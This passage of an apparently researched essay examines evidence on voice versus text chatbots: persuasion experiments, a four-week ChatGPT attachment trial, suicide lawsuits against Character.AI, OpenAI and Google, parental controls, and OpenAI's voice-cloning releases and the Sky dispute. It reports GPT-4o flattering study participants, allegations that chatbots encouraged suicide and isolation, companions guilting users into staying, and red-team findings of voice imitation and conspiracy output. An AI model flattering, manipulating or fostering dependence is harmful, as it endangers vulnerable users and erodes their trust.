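For a developer deciding whether to release a voice mode, comparing it with the same model's text is more relevant than comparing it with a human debater. A spoken chatbot that only ties with a champion debater could still change many people's minds. Speech may also have advantages that a word count doesn't measure, since a listener cannot skim and a voice can convey confidence or concern. *The Humanizing Voice* (Schroeder, Kardas and Epley, 2017) argues that during a disagreement, a person's thoughtfulness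 is evident in speech but hidden in text. A voice app can also show text on the screen while it talks, which would recover some of the speed lost by speaking.

### Experiments with spoken AI

Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, tested spoken persuasion on 616 people in Britain. Participants rated their view of feminism on a scale from 0 ("not gone far enough") to 10 ("gone too far"), then talked with GPT-4o for up to 12 minutes. The researchers randomly assigned the AI the first position, the second or none. A control group recorded their own views without talking to an AI. The researchers told the model to keep to its position if it was tenable, but did not tell it to persuade anyone.

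Spoken AI can evidently change opinions, at least for a few minutes. Compared with the control group, people moved 0.96 points towards "not far enough" when the AI argued for that view, and 0.38 points towards "too far" when it argued for that one. When the AI had no assigned position, people still moved 0.37 points towards "not far enough".

Nobody in the experiment had the same conversation in text, so it cannot show whether speech added anything. The largest shift, equivalent to nearly 10 points on a 100-point scale, looks similar to the 13 points in Hackenburg's experiments, but the two are not directly comparable because the topic, model and instructions differed. Frantzi and colleagues measured opinions only straight after the conversation. They also used a cascaded voice system, so the results may not apply to a native model that produces its own tone.

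The spoken conversations averaged 1,310 words in a little over 10 minutes, including what the participants said. In a typical 14-minute text conversation, Hackenburg's AI wrote about 1,760 words by itself. The spoken AI therefore delivered information more slowly, partly because the researchers limited its replies to roughly 90 words.

Frantzi and colleagues also found that people are poor judges of what has persuaded them. GPT-4o flattered participants or avoided challenging them in most conversations. Participants rated it as more persuasive in those conversations, but their opinions moved no further than in the others. A pleasant voice could also raise ratings without changing opinions any further, so a study that only asks people how convincing a voice sounded may overstate its influence.

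Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) tested both text and audio in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*. GPT-5 argued against each participant's initial view over four turns, and it changed beliefs more than a control conversation did in both modalities. But the audio group had only 24 people, and the matching text group had 32. With groups that small, a study can reliably detect a difference between modalities only if it is at least about three-quarters of a standard deviation, which would be very large for a change in delivery alone.

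The audio group could also read a transcript. Moore and colleagues recruited some groups at different times and warn against reading much into comparisons between them. Their study shows that GPT-5 can persuade people in a format that includes audio, but it cannot establish how persuasive audio is compared with text.

Speech may also change what the user does. *Voice-based debate with an AI adversary is associated with increased divergent ideation* (Modi Jain and Wang, 2026) analysed 957 debates between business students and an AI that took the opposite side. Students said about 263 more words when they talked than when they typed, and covered a wider range of ideas. They chose whether to talk or type, which may explain part of the difference, although most did both during the course and the analysis compared each student with themselves. The study did not measure changes of opinion. Someone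 who talks more might think of more objections to the AI's case, or might persuade themselves that the AI is right.

Frantzi and colleagues describe the evidence comparing voice agents with text agents as "sparse". They cite Voorveld and colleagues (2025), who studied text and voice agents and report that a voice with intonation suited to its information improved attitudes to a brand. This is a reason to take delivery seriously, but improving someone's attitude to a brand is very different from changing their mind about immigration or tax.

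### Video

*The (Minimal) Persuasive Advantage of Political Video over Text* (Wittenberg and colleagues, 2021), the best-known direct comparison for video, tested ordinary political messages, not AI. Hackenburg and colleagues report that it found video only slightly more persuasive than text. They also cite an experiment by Santoro and colleagues (2025) on video conversations between people, in which attentive, non-judgmental listening did not make the persuader more effective. Both results are evidence against the idea that a face and a sympathetic manner make an argument much more persuasive.

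Comparisons of honest political messages in text and recorded video are a reasonable starting point for assessing AI avatars. But an avatar, unlike a recording, can respond to the viewer and appear in whatever form a campaign thinks will appeal to that viewer. These comparisons also cannot measure the effect of a generated image that viewers take for a real photograph.

So far, the format of an exchange seems to affect persuasion more than whether it uses text, voice or video. Allowing an AI to converse, instead of sending a single message, made it about 50% more persuasive, while video made political messages only slightly more persuasive. Slowing and shortening the AI's text cut its persuasive effect by nearly a third. A developer worried about mass persuasion might therefore achieve more by limiting political conversations, or the length of replies in them, than by withholding voice output.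 Those limits would also make the chatbot less useful to people who want a thorough answer.

Withholding speech does little to limit persuasion if text remains available, because a campaigner can use text instead. It prevents only the extra influence, if any, that speech would have had. OpenAI launched GPT-4o with text alone, and later rated text as riskier than speech for persuasion, based on its own tests.

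Voice could still increase total persuasion by reaching more people. An AI that can make phone calls can talk to someone who would never spend 14 minutes typing to a chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the number of people who see a message can matter more than how persuasive it is. If reach is the main danger, limiting automated calls addresses it more directly than banning synthetic speech, which would also affect users who choose to talk to an assistant.

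### A fair comparison

To settle the matter, researchers would need to randomly assign people to read, hear or watch the same arguments from the same model. This is practical, since *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a 28-day trial that randomly assigned people to use ChatGPT only by text, only with a neutral voice or only with an expressive voice. That trial did not study political persuasion, but a persuasion trial could use similar groups.

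| Group | How the AI's words arrive | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Text, all at once | The effect of ordinary chatbot text |
| 2 | Text, at speaking pace | Compared with group 1, the effect of speed |
| 3 | Neutral voice | Compared with group 2, the effect of hearing the words |
| 4 | Expressive voice | Compared with group 3, the effect of emotion |
| 5 | Expressive voice with an avatar | Compared with group 4, the effect of a face |

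A control group would discuss something unrelated. Group 2 is the important addition because, without it, a weak result for voice could mean either that speech is unpersuasive or only that it is slow.

The trial would need two parts. In the first, everyone would get the same script, which keeps the arguments identical but rules out conversation. In the second, people would talk or type freely, and the AI's replies would vary with what each person said. Researchers could then hold constant only the model, its instructions and the facts it had to draw on. They should use one model to write all the replies and a separate one to read them aloud, since a native voice model might choose different words when speaking. They could test a native voice model afterwards for comparison, since that is the product people actually use.

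An experiment comparing speech with text cannot keep both time and content equal, because the same reply takes longer to hear than to read. Researchers could run some conversations for a fixed time and others for a fixed number of words. Fixing the time would be closer to real life, where attention is limited, while fixing the word count would show whether a claim is more persuasive when spoken than when written.

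The main outcome should be the change in people's opinions, along with something they do, such as donating. Studies should also plan for dropout. Frantzi and colleagues lost about 29% of the people who passed their first attention check, and some people may leave a study when they learn they have to speak. Checking that people have a working microphone and are willing to talk before assigning them to groups would help keep the groups comparable.

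The trial would have to be large, with about 1,600 people per group to detect a 2-point difference between voice and text. This estimate uses a common rule of thumb, 16σ²/δ² people per group, where σ is the standard deviation of the outcome and δ is the difference to detect. The margins of error in Hackenburg's experiments imply a σ of about 20 points, after adjusting for people's initial opinions.

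Differences are even harder to detect at a delayed follow-up. If 40% of the effect remains after a month, a 2-point difference shrinks to 0.8 points, and detecting it would take about 10,000 people per group. A smaller trial could still show whether opinions formed by listening last much longer than those formed by reading, which would matter more than a slight immediate advantage.

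## Emotional attachment by text and voice

Attachment to a chatbot can take weeks or months to form, so a 14-minute experiment can show very little about it. The best evidence on whether voice deepens attachment is the 28-day ChatGPT trial mentioned above, which OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran with 981 participants. The researchers have since revised the trial's main conclusion, but some later papers still rely on the original. Neither conclusion supports the view that voice makes people more dependent than text does, although the trial was poorly suited to detecting harm to a small number of heavy users.

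### Why voice might deepen attachment

Speech can express feeling in ways that print cannot, such as a softened tone or a laugh, and someone who hears warmth in a voice may come to believe that the speaker cares. There is good evidence that speech makes a chatbot seem more human. *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024) found that 2,165 Americans using a simulated chatbot, which replied either in text or in text and speech together, attributed more human characteristics to the version that spoke. But the experiment was about trust in the chatbot's information, so it did not test whether people who find a chatbot more human go on to depend on it.

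Voice could also increase attachment because it is convenient. People can talk to a chatbot while cooking or lying in bed, when they would not bother to type, so they may spend more time with it.

Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) hypothesized in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* that real-time speech would encourage emotional use, and their first data seemed to confirm it. They ran 25 automatic classifiers on 398,707 ChatGPT conversations from October and November 2024, looking for signs of emotional involvement such as pet names and requests for support. Most of these signs were 3 to 10 times as common in voice conversations as in text.

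In the same data, the signs were slightly less common in Advanced Voice Mode than in the older cascaded mode, which does not fit the hypothesis that expressive speech draws out emotion. Phang and colleagues suggest that users had not yet grown accustomed to the new mode. Alternatively, people who want an emotional conversation may tend to choose voice, whatever it sounds like. Platform data cannot show whether voice makes users more emotional or attracts users who already are, so the researchers also ran a trial.

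### The design of the trial

Cathy Mengying Fang of the MIT Media Lab led the trial. The researchers gave each participant a ChatGPT account running GPT-4o and asked them to use it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice. Both voices used Advanced Voice Mode. Custom instructions made the neutral voice more distant and professional than usual and the engaging voice livelier.

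The researchers also randomly assigned each participant one of three types of conversation. Some participants received a personal prompt each day, such as a request for help reflecting on a treasured memory. Others received a practical prompt, such as one about budgeting, and the rest could talk about anything. The three modalities and three types of conversation made nine groups of about 109 people each.

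The trial had four main outcomes, all based on questionnaires.

| Outcome | Scale | First measured |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 1 to 4 | Start of the trial |
| Socialising with other people | 0 to 5 | Start of the trial |
| Emotional dependence on the chatbot | 1 to 5 | End of week 1 |
| Problematic use, such as compulsive use | 1 to 5 | End of week 1 |

It makes sense that the trial first measured dependence and problematic use after a week, since people can hardly depend on a chatbot they have not yet used. But the trial's measure of change therefore leaves out any changes during that first week, when the novelty of a talking chatbot was presumably greatest. Nearly 70% of participants had never used ChatGPT's voice before.

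### How the conclusion changed

The first version of the results, from March 2025, mildly favoured voice. Phang and colleagues' summary says that people who used either voice were less lonely, less dependent and less prone to problematic use than text users, after controlling for time spent with the chatbot. The advantage shrank with heavy use, especially for the neutral voice. People who used that voice for longer socialised less and had more problematic use than comparable text users.

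The revised abstract no longer reports a benefit from voice. It reports that neither the modality nor the type of conversation had a significant effect on the outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever group they were in.

Some papers still repeat the old conclusion. *The User-In-Context Framework* (July 2026) describes the trial as finding that modality influenced emotional dependence and problematic use. *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI* (November 2026) cites the trial as finding no significant effect on loneliness or socialising.

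### Why controlling for time can mislead

Participants in the text group used ChatGPT for an average of 4.35 minutes a day, compared with 5.56 in the neutral voice group and 6.16 in the engaging voice group. The engaging voice group averaged 1.81 minutes a day more than the text group, or about 42%. Since the researchers assigned modalities at random, the voice probably caused much of the increase.

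If extra time with a chatbot makes people more dependent, some of the harm from voice would come through those extra minutes. An analysis that controls for time compares people who spent equally long with the chatbot, which removes that part of the harm. The relationship is:

total effect of voice = effect at a given amount of use + (extra minutes × effect per minute)

Suppose, for illustration, that each extra minute of daily use raises dependence by 0.05 points on the five-point scale. The engaging voice's 1.81 extra minutes would then raise it by about 0.09 points. Suppose also that, for the same amount of use, the voice leaves people 0.09 points less dependent than text does. The two effects would cancel out, leaving voice and text users equally dependent. But an analysis that controls for time would show only the second effect, so the voice would appear to reduce dependence relative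 to text.

This pattern matches the trial's two conclusions, but it may not explain why they differ. The total effect matters more to a developer deciding whether to release a voice mode, because users who get the voice will also spend the extra time with it.

Controlling for time can also bias the comparison. Someone who types to ChatGPT for 15 minutes a day, when the trial asks for five, may be unusually lonely, while someone who talks to it for 15 minutes may just enjoy the voice. Matching the two on time would then compare lonelier text users with more ordinary voice users, making voice look better than it is. Random assignment normally prevents this bias, unless the analysis adjusts for something the assignment affected, such as time spent.

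Some of the extra time may also be due to speech being slower than text, rather than users wanting to talk more. That weakens the case that voice causes harm by increasing time spent, because the extra minutes may not have contained more conversation.

### What the trial could have missed

The trial found no significant effect, but a small one could still exist. By the rule of thumb used above for a persuasion trial, about 327 people per modality is enough to reliably detect an average difference of roughly a fifth of a standard deviation. That would catch a moderate effect on most users.

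The trial might miss a severe effect on a small share of users. If voice raised dependence by one standard deviation in one user in 20 and did nothing to the rest, the average would rise by only 0.05 standard deviations, far too little for this trial to detect. Yet hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT, so one in 20 would be millions of people. Phang and colleagues also note that effects on a small population may not show up in an average, and they recommend studying the heaviest users.

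There were few heavy users in the trial. At the average daily rates, a participant in the text group spent about two hours with ChatGPT over the month, and one in the engaging voice group spent just under three. Many people who describe themselves as attached to a chatbot would spend that long in a day or two. The most common condition among the top tenth of users was the engaging voice with no set topic, which is probably the closest to how people use companion chatbots. Although this reflects how long people talked rather than how dependent they became, it is some reason for concern about voice.

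The trial also had no comparison group without a chatbot. Participants were less lonely and socialised less at the end than at the start, but the trial cannot show whether ChatGPT caused either change. They might have become less lonely anyway, or because someone was paying attention to them.

The comparison between text and voice did not fully isolate the effect of modality. Phang and colleagues describe special instructions for the two voices but not for text, so the groups may also have differed in the chatbot's personality. People in the voice groups could also type, because the researchers could not turn text off.

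Many participants also dropped out or failed to meet the requirements. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, the researchers analysed 981, or 39%. They excluded 644 for missing too many daily tasks, 101 for using the chatbot too little, and 29 who typed when they should have talked. They had planned these exclusions in advance, but removing people for how they behaved after assignment can still make the groups less comparable. For example, if people who disliked the voice were more likely to give up, those who remained would have liked it more than average.

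### Heavy users and the choice to use voice

To study heavy users, Phang and colleagues followed about 6,000 people who mostly spoke English and had been among the 1,000 most active users of Advanced Voice Mode on at least one day. Signs of emotional involvement were more common in their conversations than in those of randomly chosen voice users, and some signs, such as pet names, were more than twice as common.

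Even among these people, emotional use was rare. Most users almost never triggered most of the classifiers. The tenth of users with the highest rates triggered them regularly, and a small number did so in more than half of their conversations. Most people's rates stayed flat or fell over the three months of the study, while a minority's rose. The researchers could not tell whether the model or events in those users' lives caused the increases.

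Both groups in this analysis used voice, so it cannot show whether heavy text use is any different. The trial, in which researchers assigned people a modality, is more informative on that point. It found no clear evidence that voice users showed more emotion than text users. ChatGPT showed more signs of emotional engagement in text than in either the engaging or the neutral voice. The engaging voice expressed more emotion than the neutral one, but the people talking to it did not clearly show more emotion in return.

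Phang and colleagues conclude that the large gap on the platform arises because people who want an emotional conversation choose voice. Without a voice mode, many of these people would presumably type instead, so withholding it would do little to reduce how often they confide in the chatbot.

This conclusion may not hold for people who seek out a voice companion and pick its voice, since they could become more attached than the trial's participants did. The trial assigned voices to people who might not have wanted them, and did not let them choose between a male-sounding and a female-sounding one. Phang and colleagues acknowledge that assigned use probably reduces emotional use.

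*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* provides some support for this objection. In two of its experiments, people said whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a human stranger or an AI, and then got one or the other at random. People rated the AI as more empathetic than the human only if they had wanted the AI, although the AI's messages were no more empathetic in those conversations. If the same is true of modality, the trial underestimates what voice does to the people who choose it. Nobody seems to have tested this.

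### What people talk about

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* also uses data from the four-week trial, to examine whether a month with ChatGPT changed who people would turn to about personal problems. People could select both AI and a human. The proportion who would choose AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the proportion who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%.

The change depended heavily on the type of conversation.

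| Type of conversation | Would choose AI, before | Would choose AI, after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% |

The analysis controlled for modality and for people's initial preferences, so neither should explain the result. The result does not necessarily conflict with the revised abstract, which reports no significant effect of the assigned condition on different outcomes. A person can become more willing to confide in a chatbot without becoming lonelier or feeling distressed when it is unavailable. This willingness could still be an early step towards dependence, but the trial ended too soon to find out.

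Text is enough to produce this shift. In the two experiments with human strangers, all the conversations were typed and lasted five minutes. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI over a human stranger next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. The comparison probably favors AI, because the alternative was a stranger rather than a friend or therapist, and the human listeners wrote only about a quarter as many words per message as the AI.

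Limiting what a chatbot does in personal conversations might therefore do more to prevent attachment than limiting its voice, but it is hard to tell when those conversations begin. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) argues that people rarely set out to get emotional support from AI. They ask for help with a task, mention a problem along the way, and receive a kind reply. A restriction that covered only companion apps, or only requests for comfort, would miss these conversations.

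### Companion chatbots, smart speakers and avatars

Other trials had the comparison groups that the four-week trial lacked, and their results on the appeal of companion chatbots are mixed. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a study in which 296 first-semester students texted another student, texted a supportive chatbot or wrote a one-sentence journal entry every day for two weeks. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. If this applies to ChatGPT, the fall in loneliness during the four-week trial may have had little to do with the chatbot.

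*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared a companion chatbot with word games. Four weeks after the study ended, 14 of the 65 chatbot users who answered a follow-up survey had gone back to the chatbot at some point, compared with 40 of the 65 people who had played word games. Most people evidently do not become dependent on a companion just because a researcher asks them to use it. But 6 of the 14 were still using the chatbot, and the study was too small to show much about people like them.

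Some research finds benefits. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, cites experiments in which talking to a companion temporarily relieved loneliness, largely because people felt heard. It also cites a study in which 3% of users of Replika, a companion app, said it had helped prevent them from taking their own lives. These benefits complicate any restriction, since a feature that makes some users dependent may help others.

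There is less research on voice companions, and most of it concerns older people. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a study of 291 older adults living alone, in which those who often used an AI smart speaker were less lonely two months later. In a second study, 50 older adults with chronic pain used a voice assistant twice a day for 12 weeks, and loneliness fell among those with an enhanced routine. Neither study compared voice with text. Text may not be practical for people with poor eyesight or painful hands, so withholding voice would disadvantage them more than most users.

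There is even less evidence on whether a face adds to attachment. *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI* describes software that connects an animated avatar to a commercial voice chatbot, so that researchers can add a face without changing what the chatbot says. The paper treats the avatar's effect as untested. Companies already sell companions with avatars.

### Deaths and lawsuits

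The best-known legal cases over attachment to chatbots began with text conversations. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the companion service Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide that February. She alleged that he had become dependent on a chatbot modelled on a television character, and that the company had designed the service to foster such attachments. Setzer had mostly typed to the chatbot, and Character.AI did not introduce two-way voice calls until June 2024, after his death. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the chatbot caused his death.

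In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT, which he first used for schoolwork, became his closest confidant over months of typed conversations, discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him plan his death. OpenAI denies responsibility and says ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* describes emotional dependence that starts incidentally, and his alleged shift from schoolwork to confiding in ChatGPT is an extreme example.

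Voice is more prominent in a lawsuit that Joel Gavalas brought against Google in March 2026 over the death of his son Jonathan, aged 36. The complaint alleges that Jonathan began using Google's chatbot, Gemini, for everyday tasks, moved on to its voice mode, Gemini Live, and came to believe that Gemini was his wife. It alleges that the chatbot encouraged his delusions and then his suicide. Google says Gemini told him that it was an AI and repeatedly referred him to a crisis line. Even if the allegations are true, they do not show how much the voice contributed, because Joel Gavalas also criticises what the chatbot said and how it kept up the relationship.

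These cases suggest that a dangerous attachment can form without voice, if the allegations about the text conversations are broadly right. They cannot show that text is more dangerous than voice. If people type 95% of their conversations, and text and voice carry the same risk per conversation, there will be about 19 text cases for every voice case. Lawsuits are also a poor sample of harm, since they depend on a family finding the conversations and a lawyer taking the case. Families may find it harder to show what a voice contributed, since a transcript does not record tone.

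### Restrictions for minors

All the participants in the four-week trial were adults, and their average age was about 40. Teenagers might respond to voice differently. In a survey of 1,060 teenagers cited in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, 12% had already used AI companions for emotional or mental health support.

OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025. A parent who links their account to a teenager's can turn off voice, image generation or memory separately, and can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable. With voice off, the teenager can still have the same conversation by typing, so on the evidence so far, turning it off seems unlikely to prevent much attachment. Turning off memory might do more, because it limits the chatbot's ability to continue a relationship, and so might quiet hours, because they limit time spent with it. This is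 also a guess, because the trial found only a correlation between heavy use and dependence. People who socialised less at the start used ChatGPT slightly more, so some may have been heavy users because they were already isolated.

Parental controls also depend on parents. A teenager with an attentive parent is more likely to have a linked account and is probably at lower risk to begin with.

Character.AI took a broader approach in October 2025, when it announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. Until then, it would limit them to two hours of chat a day and lower that limit over time. Minors could still use other features, such as tools for making videos and stories. The ban applied to a type of interaction rather than a modality, so a teenager could not get around it by switching from voice to text.

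That seems to fit better with how young people describe the problem. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) analyses teenagers' Reddit posts about relying too heavily on Character.AI, Replika, ChatGPT and Janitor AI. Its themes include roleplay, the chatbots' personas, guilt about depending on them, and effects on offline relationships, all of which can arise in text.

*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), based on interviews with users of companion chatbots, describes how a chatbot's words can make it hard for users to leave. Companions often expressed needs of their own, which made users feel responsible for looking after them. One companion told a user that her parents, who disapproved of a concert, might not understand how precious the experience was to her. A rule against such behaviour would apply equally to text and speech, and would still allow a homework helper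 to use voice.

But a ban on one service can send teenagers to another. Someone under 18 who loses access to Character.AI can try a general chatbot, use a service with weaker age checks, or lie about their age. The posts about several services show that alternatives exist, but not how many people move between them. A general chatbot may or may not be safer than a companion app, depending on how it responds when the teenager tries to recreate the old relationship.

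### When a feature is withdrawn

A restriction can itself cause harm if people are already attached to what it removes. In the best-known example, Replika's maker, Luka, blocked erotic roleplay in February 2023, and users complained that their companions had become cold or seemed like different people. Some described grief, and moderators of a Reddit forum for Replika users posted suicide-prevention resources. The following month, Luka restored the old behaviour for people who had joined before February.

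*Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* (Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies of people whose AI companions had changed or disappeared because of updates, content filters or server shutdowns. Users commonly described distress at separation, symptoms of depression, and something like grief. Other people tended to dismiss these feelings, which could leave users more isolated.

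The review can't show how common such reactions are, because it selected studies about dependence and loss, and people who were indifferent to an update have little reason to write about it or volunteer for an interview. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026) has a similar limitation. It found emotional attachment in 19.81% of the posts it analysed about Character.AI, including posts from people grieving for a chatbot they could no longer reach, but that figure doesn't measure the share of users who were attached.

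Individual accounts show how strongly users can react. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) summarises the case of a user who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with a companion chatbot over more than a year, while isolated and under stress. After an update made the chatbot more distant, the user felt rejected and manipulated, despite knowing it was not human, and stopped using it.

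In many of these cases people grieved for a personality and a shared history, which a chatbot can have in text alone. A voice can matter too. In the survey by Phang and colleagues, ChatGPT users reported some sensitivity to changes in the model's voice or personality, and heavy voice users reported slightly more distress at such changes than other voice users. The question combined voice and personality, so it is unclear how much people minded losing a particular voice.

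If a developer has serious doubts about a feature, the risk that users will grieve its loss is a reason to restrict it before release. People who have never had an expressive voice companion cannot mourn one, but restricting it a year after release could hurt the most dependent users, who are also the people the restriction is most likely meant to protect. Staged release can therefore be useful even if it does not prevent misuse, but only if the developer looks for attachment during the early stages. A four-week test with light users would probably miss it, and tests like those behind GPT-Live's emotional-reliance scores might too.

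A developer that has to withdraw a feature can do so gradually. Character.AI gave minors about four weeks' notice and reduced their chat time in steps, whereas Replika's users had little or no warning. A gradual withdrawal gives people time to say goodbye and save their conversations, but there is no good evidence yet on whether it causes less distress.

Saving conversations may also help users continue the relationship elsewhere. Alcívar Ponce and colleagues describe users who exported their chat histories, wrote down their companion's traits and used them to rebuild it on another platform. The restriction moved these users' attachment to a new provider, which may have had fewer safeguards. They also describe users who avoided all chatbots afterwards. The restriction ended these users' attachment, but losing it caused them distress.

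## Withholding and releasing synthetic voices

The evidence on persuasion and attachment gives developers only weak reasons to withhold speech. Impersonation is a stronger reason, because the voice itself deceives the victim. Voice cloning uses a recording of a person to produce speech that sounds like them. OpenAI has restricted its voice-cloning technology since building it in late 2022, while several other companies have sold voice cloning to almost anyone who provides an email address.

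### Voice Engine and custom voices

OpenAI's voice-cloning model, Voice Engine, needs only a text and a 15-second sample of the speaker. *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (OpenAI, 2024) explains that OpenAI trained the model on recordings paired with transcripts, so that it learned to predict how different speakers would say a given text. To produce speech, the model starts with random noise and removes it step by step until the result resembles how the person in the sample would say the words. OpenAI does not retrain the model for each speaker, so adding a voice takes little more than a new sample.

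In November 2023, OpenAI opened a text-to-speech service to developers with six preset voices, each made by the same process from a 15-second sample of a professional actor. Customers could have cloned anyone's voice if they had been able to supply their own samples. OpenAI was therefore restricting who could supply the sample, and it could relax that restriction without changing the model.

| Date | Who could use which voices |
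|---|---|
| September 2023 | ChatGPT users: five preset voices |
| November 2023 | Developers: six preset voices |
| March 2024 | A few partners: voices made from recordings |
| December 2025 | Eligible customers: voices made from recordings |
| October 2026 | All API customers: voices made from a text description; eligible customers: voices made from recordings |

OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) describes the partners' tests. In one, doctors restored the voice of a young patient with a vascular brain tumour, using audio from a video she had recorded for a school project. Partners had to get the original speaker's explicit consent and tell listeners that the voice was AI-generated, and they could not let individual users create their own voices. OpenAI chose not to release the tool widely. It argued that any broad release of such technology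 should include a check that the original speaker is knowingly adding their voice, and a "no-go voice list" to block voices too similar to those of prominent people.

By December 2025, OpenAI was selling the feature as Custom Voices. In *Updates for developers building with voice*, Salama (2025) said companies could use it to give a support agent or brand character a distinctive voice, and told customers to ask OpenAI's staff about access.

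By October 2026, OpenAI's documentation listed two ways to make a voice. Any API customer could create one from a written description, such as a calm adult with an American accent, without a recording or anyone's consent. The rules barred children's voices and requests to imitate a named person or a fictional character. Making a voice from a recording still required OpenAI's approval. The speaker had to record a fixed sentence of consent, available in 16 languages, and a separate sample of up to a minute. OpenAI rejected the request if the two recordings came from different people.

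This is the consent check that OpenAI called for in 2024. The documentation does not mention a no-go list, though OpenAI may run one without disclosing it. Such a list would also be useful for described voices, because a customer could describe a celebrity's way of speaking without naming them, though the result would probably be only a rough likeness.

The consent check also excludes some of the people with the best reasons to clone a voice. The patient in the 2024 preview would probably fail it because she could no longer read the sentence in the voice her doctors wanted to restore.

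### The launch of Advanced Voice Mode

OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o's speech on 13 May 2024 and said paying users would begin to get it within weeks. In late June, it postponed the first release by a month. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI delays release of new ChatGPT Voice Mode*, the company said it needed the time partly to improve the model's ability to "detect and refuse certain content". Bloomberg's *OpenAI delays launch of voice assistant to address safety issues* reports that OpenAI also wanted to be sure it could handle requests from millions of users. As with the text-only launch in May, it is unclear how much of the delay was due to safety.

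Quartz reported that a small group of subscribers got Advanced Voice Mode in late July, with four preset voices. Bloomberg's *OpenAI rolls out new voice assistant to all paid ChatGPT users* describes the wider release in September, when OpenAI raised the number of voices to nine. That version still could not comment on what a phone's camera showed, a feature OpenAI had demonstrated in May. In October, OpenAI's *Introducing the Realtime API* (2024) announced a similar service for developers, with six preset voices. Nobody outside OpenAI could add a voice at any of these stages.

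More than 100 outside testers, from 29 countries, had tried the model before the July release. OpenAI organised their work in four phases.

| Phase | Testers | What they tested |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Early versions, one exchange at a time |
| 2 | 30 | Versions with early safeguards, including longer conversations |
| 3 | 65 | Versions with improved safeguards, which could also produce images |
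| 4 | 65 | Near-final versions, talking in real time through the iPhone app |

Most surprisingly, the model occasionally imitated users' own voices. OpenAI did not say in which phase this happened or explain the cause. One plausible cause is that a native speech model continues a conversation that already contains the user's voice, so it can produce more speech in that voice. A rule against impersonation would not have prevented this, because no user was trying to impersonate anyone. OpenAI therefore had reason to check the model's output as well, which it did with its preset-voice classifier.

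Testers also got the model to repeat false information and produce conspiracy theories aloud, and noticed that it spoke some languages with a foreign accent. OpenAI separately measured how the model responded when asked to judge a speaker from their voice. The model was supposed to refuse to guess the speaker's intelligence, for example, and to give cautious answers about their accent. An early version responded correctly 60% of the time, and the released version 84%.

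The testing ended in late June, when OpenAI had planned to begin the release. The extra month, whatever its main cause, therefore probably helped with safety because it gave OpenAI time to act on the last results.

### The Sky dispute

OpenAI used preset voices but still faced a complaint about likeness, meaning a recognisable depiction of a real person's face, body or voice. After the May 2024 demonstration, many people thought Sky, one of ChatGPT's first five voices, sounded like Scarlett Johansson, who voiced an AI in the 2013 film *Her*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, encouraged the comparison by posting only the film's title. In NPR's *Scarlett Johansson says she is 'shocked, angered' over new ChatGPT voice* (2024), Johansson said that Altman had asked to license her voice the previous September, that she had declined, and that he had approached her again two days before the launch.

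OpenAI denied copying Johansson and said Sky was the natural voice of another actress, whom it did not name. According to OpenAI's *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024), the casting call went out in May 2023 and drew more than 400 submissions, and the five chosen actors recorded in June and July. It dates Altman's first conversation with Johansson about becoming a sixth voice to 11 September, two weeks before the voices launched. If these dates are right, OpenAI did not hire the actress as a substitute after Johansson refused, though someone could still have had Johansson in mind during casting.

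At NPR's request, a speech laboratory at Arizona State University compared ChatGPT's Sky voice with the voices of about 600 professional actresses. NPR's *Voice analysis shows striking similarity between Scarlett Johansson and ChatGPT* (2024) reports that Johansson's voice was more similar to Sky than 98% of the other actresses' voices were, and that the two voices implied vocal tracts of the same length. But Sky was slightly higher-pitched and more expressive, and the analysis often rated Anne Hathaway's and Keri Russell's voices as more similar to Sky than Johansson's was.

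OpenAI paused Sky on 19 May, six days after the demonstration. The preset-voice classifier could not have prevented the dispute, because Sky was an approved voice. A no-go list might have, but deciding how similar is too similar would be hard. If Johansson's voice was closer to Sky than those of 98% of about 600 actresses, roughly a dozen were even closer. A list strict enough to reject Sky because of Johansson could also have rejected it because of any of those dozen, and would probably reject many working actors who sound like someone famous.

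Preset voices make it easier to resolve a complaint that a synthetic voice imitates a real person. OpenAI could withdraw Sky from all its products at once, but imitations of Johansson would have been much harder to find if users could have created their own voices.

### Impersonation with other companies' tools

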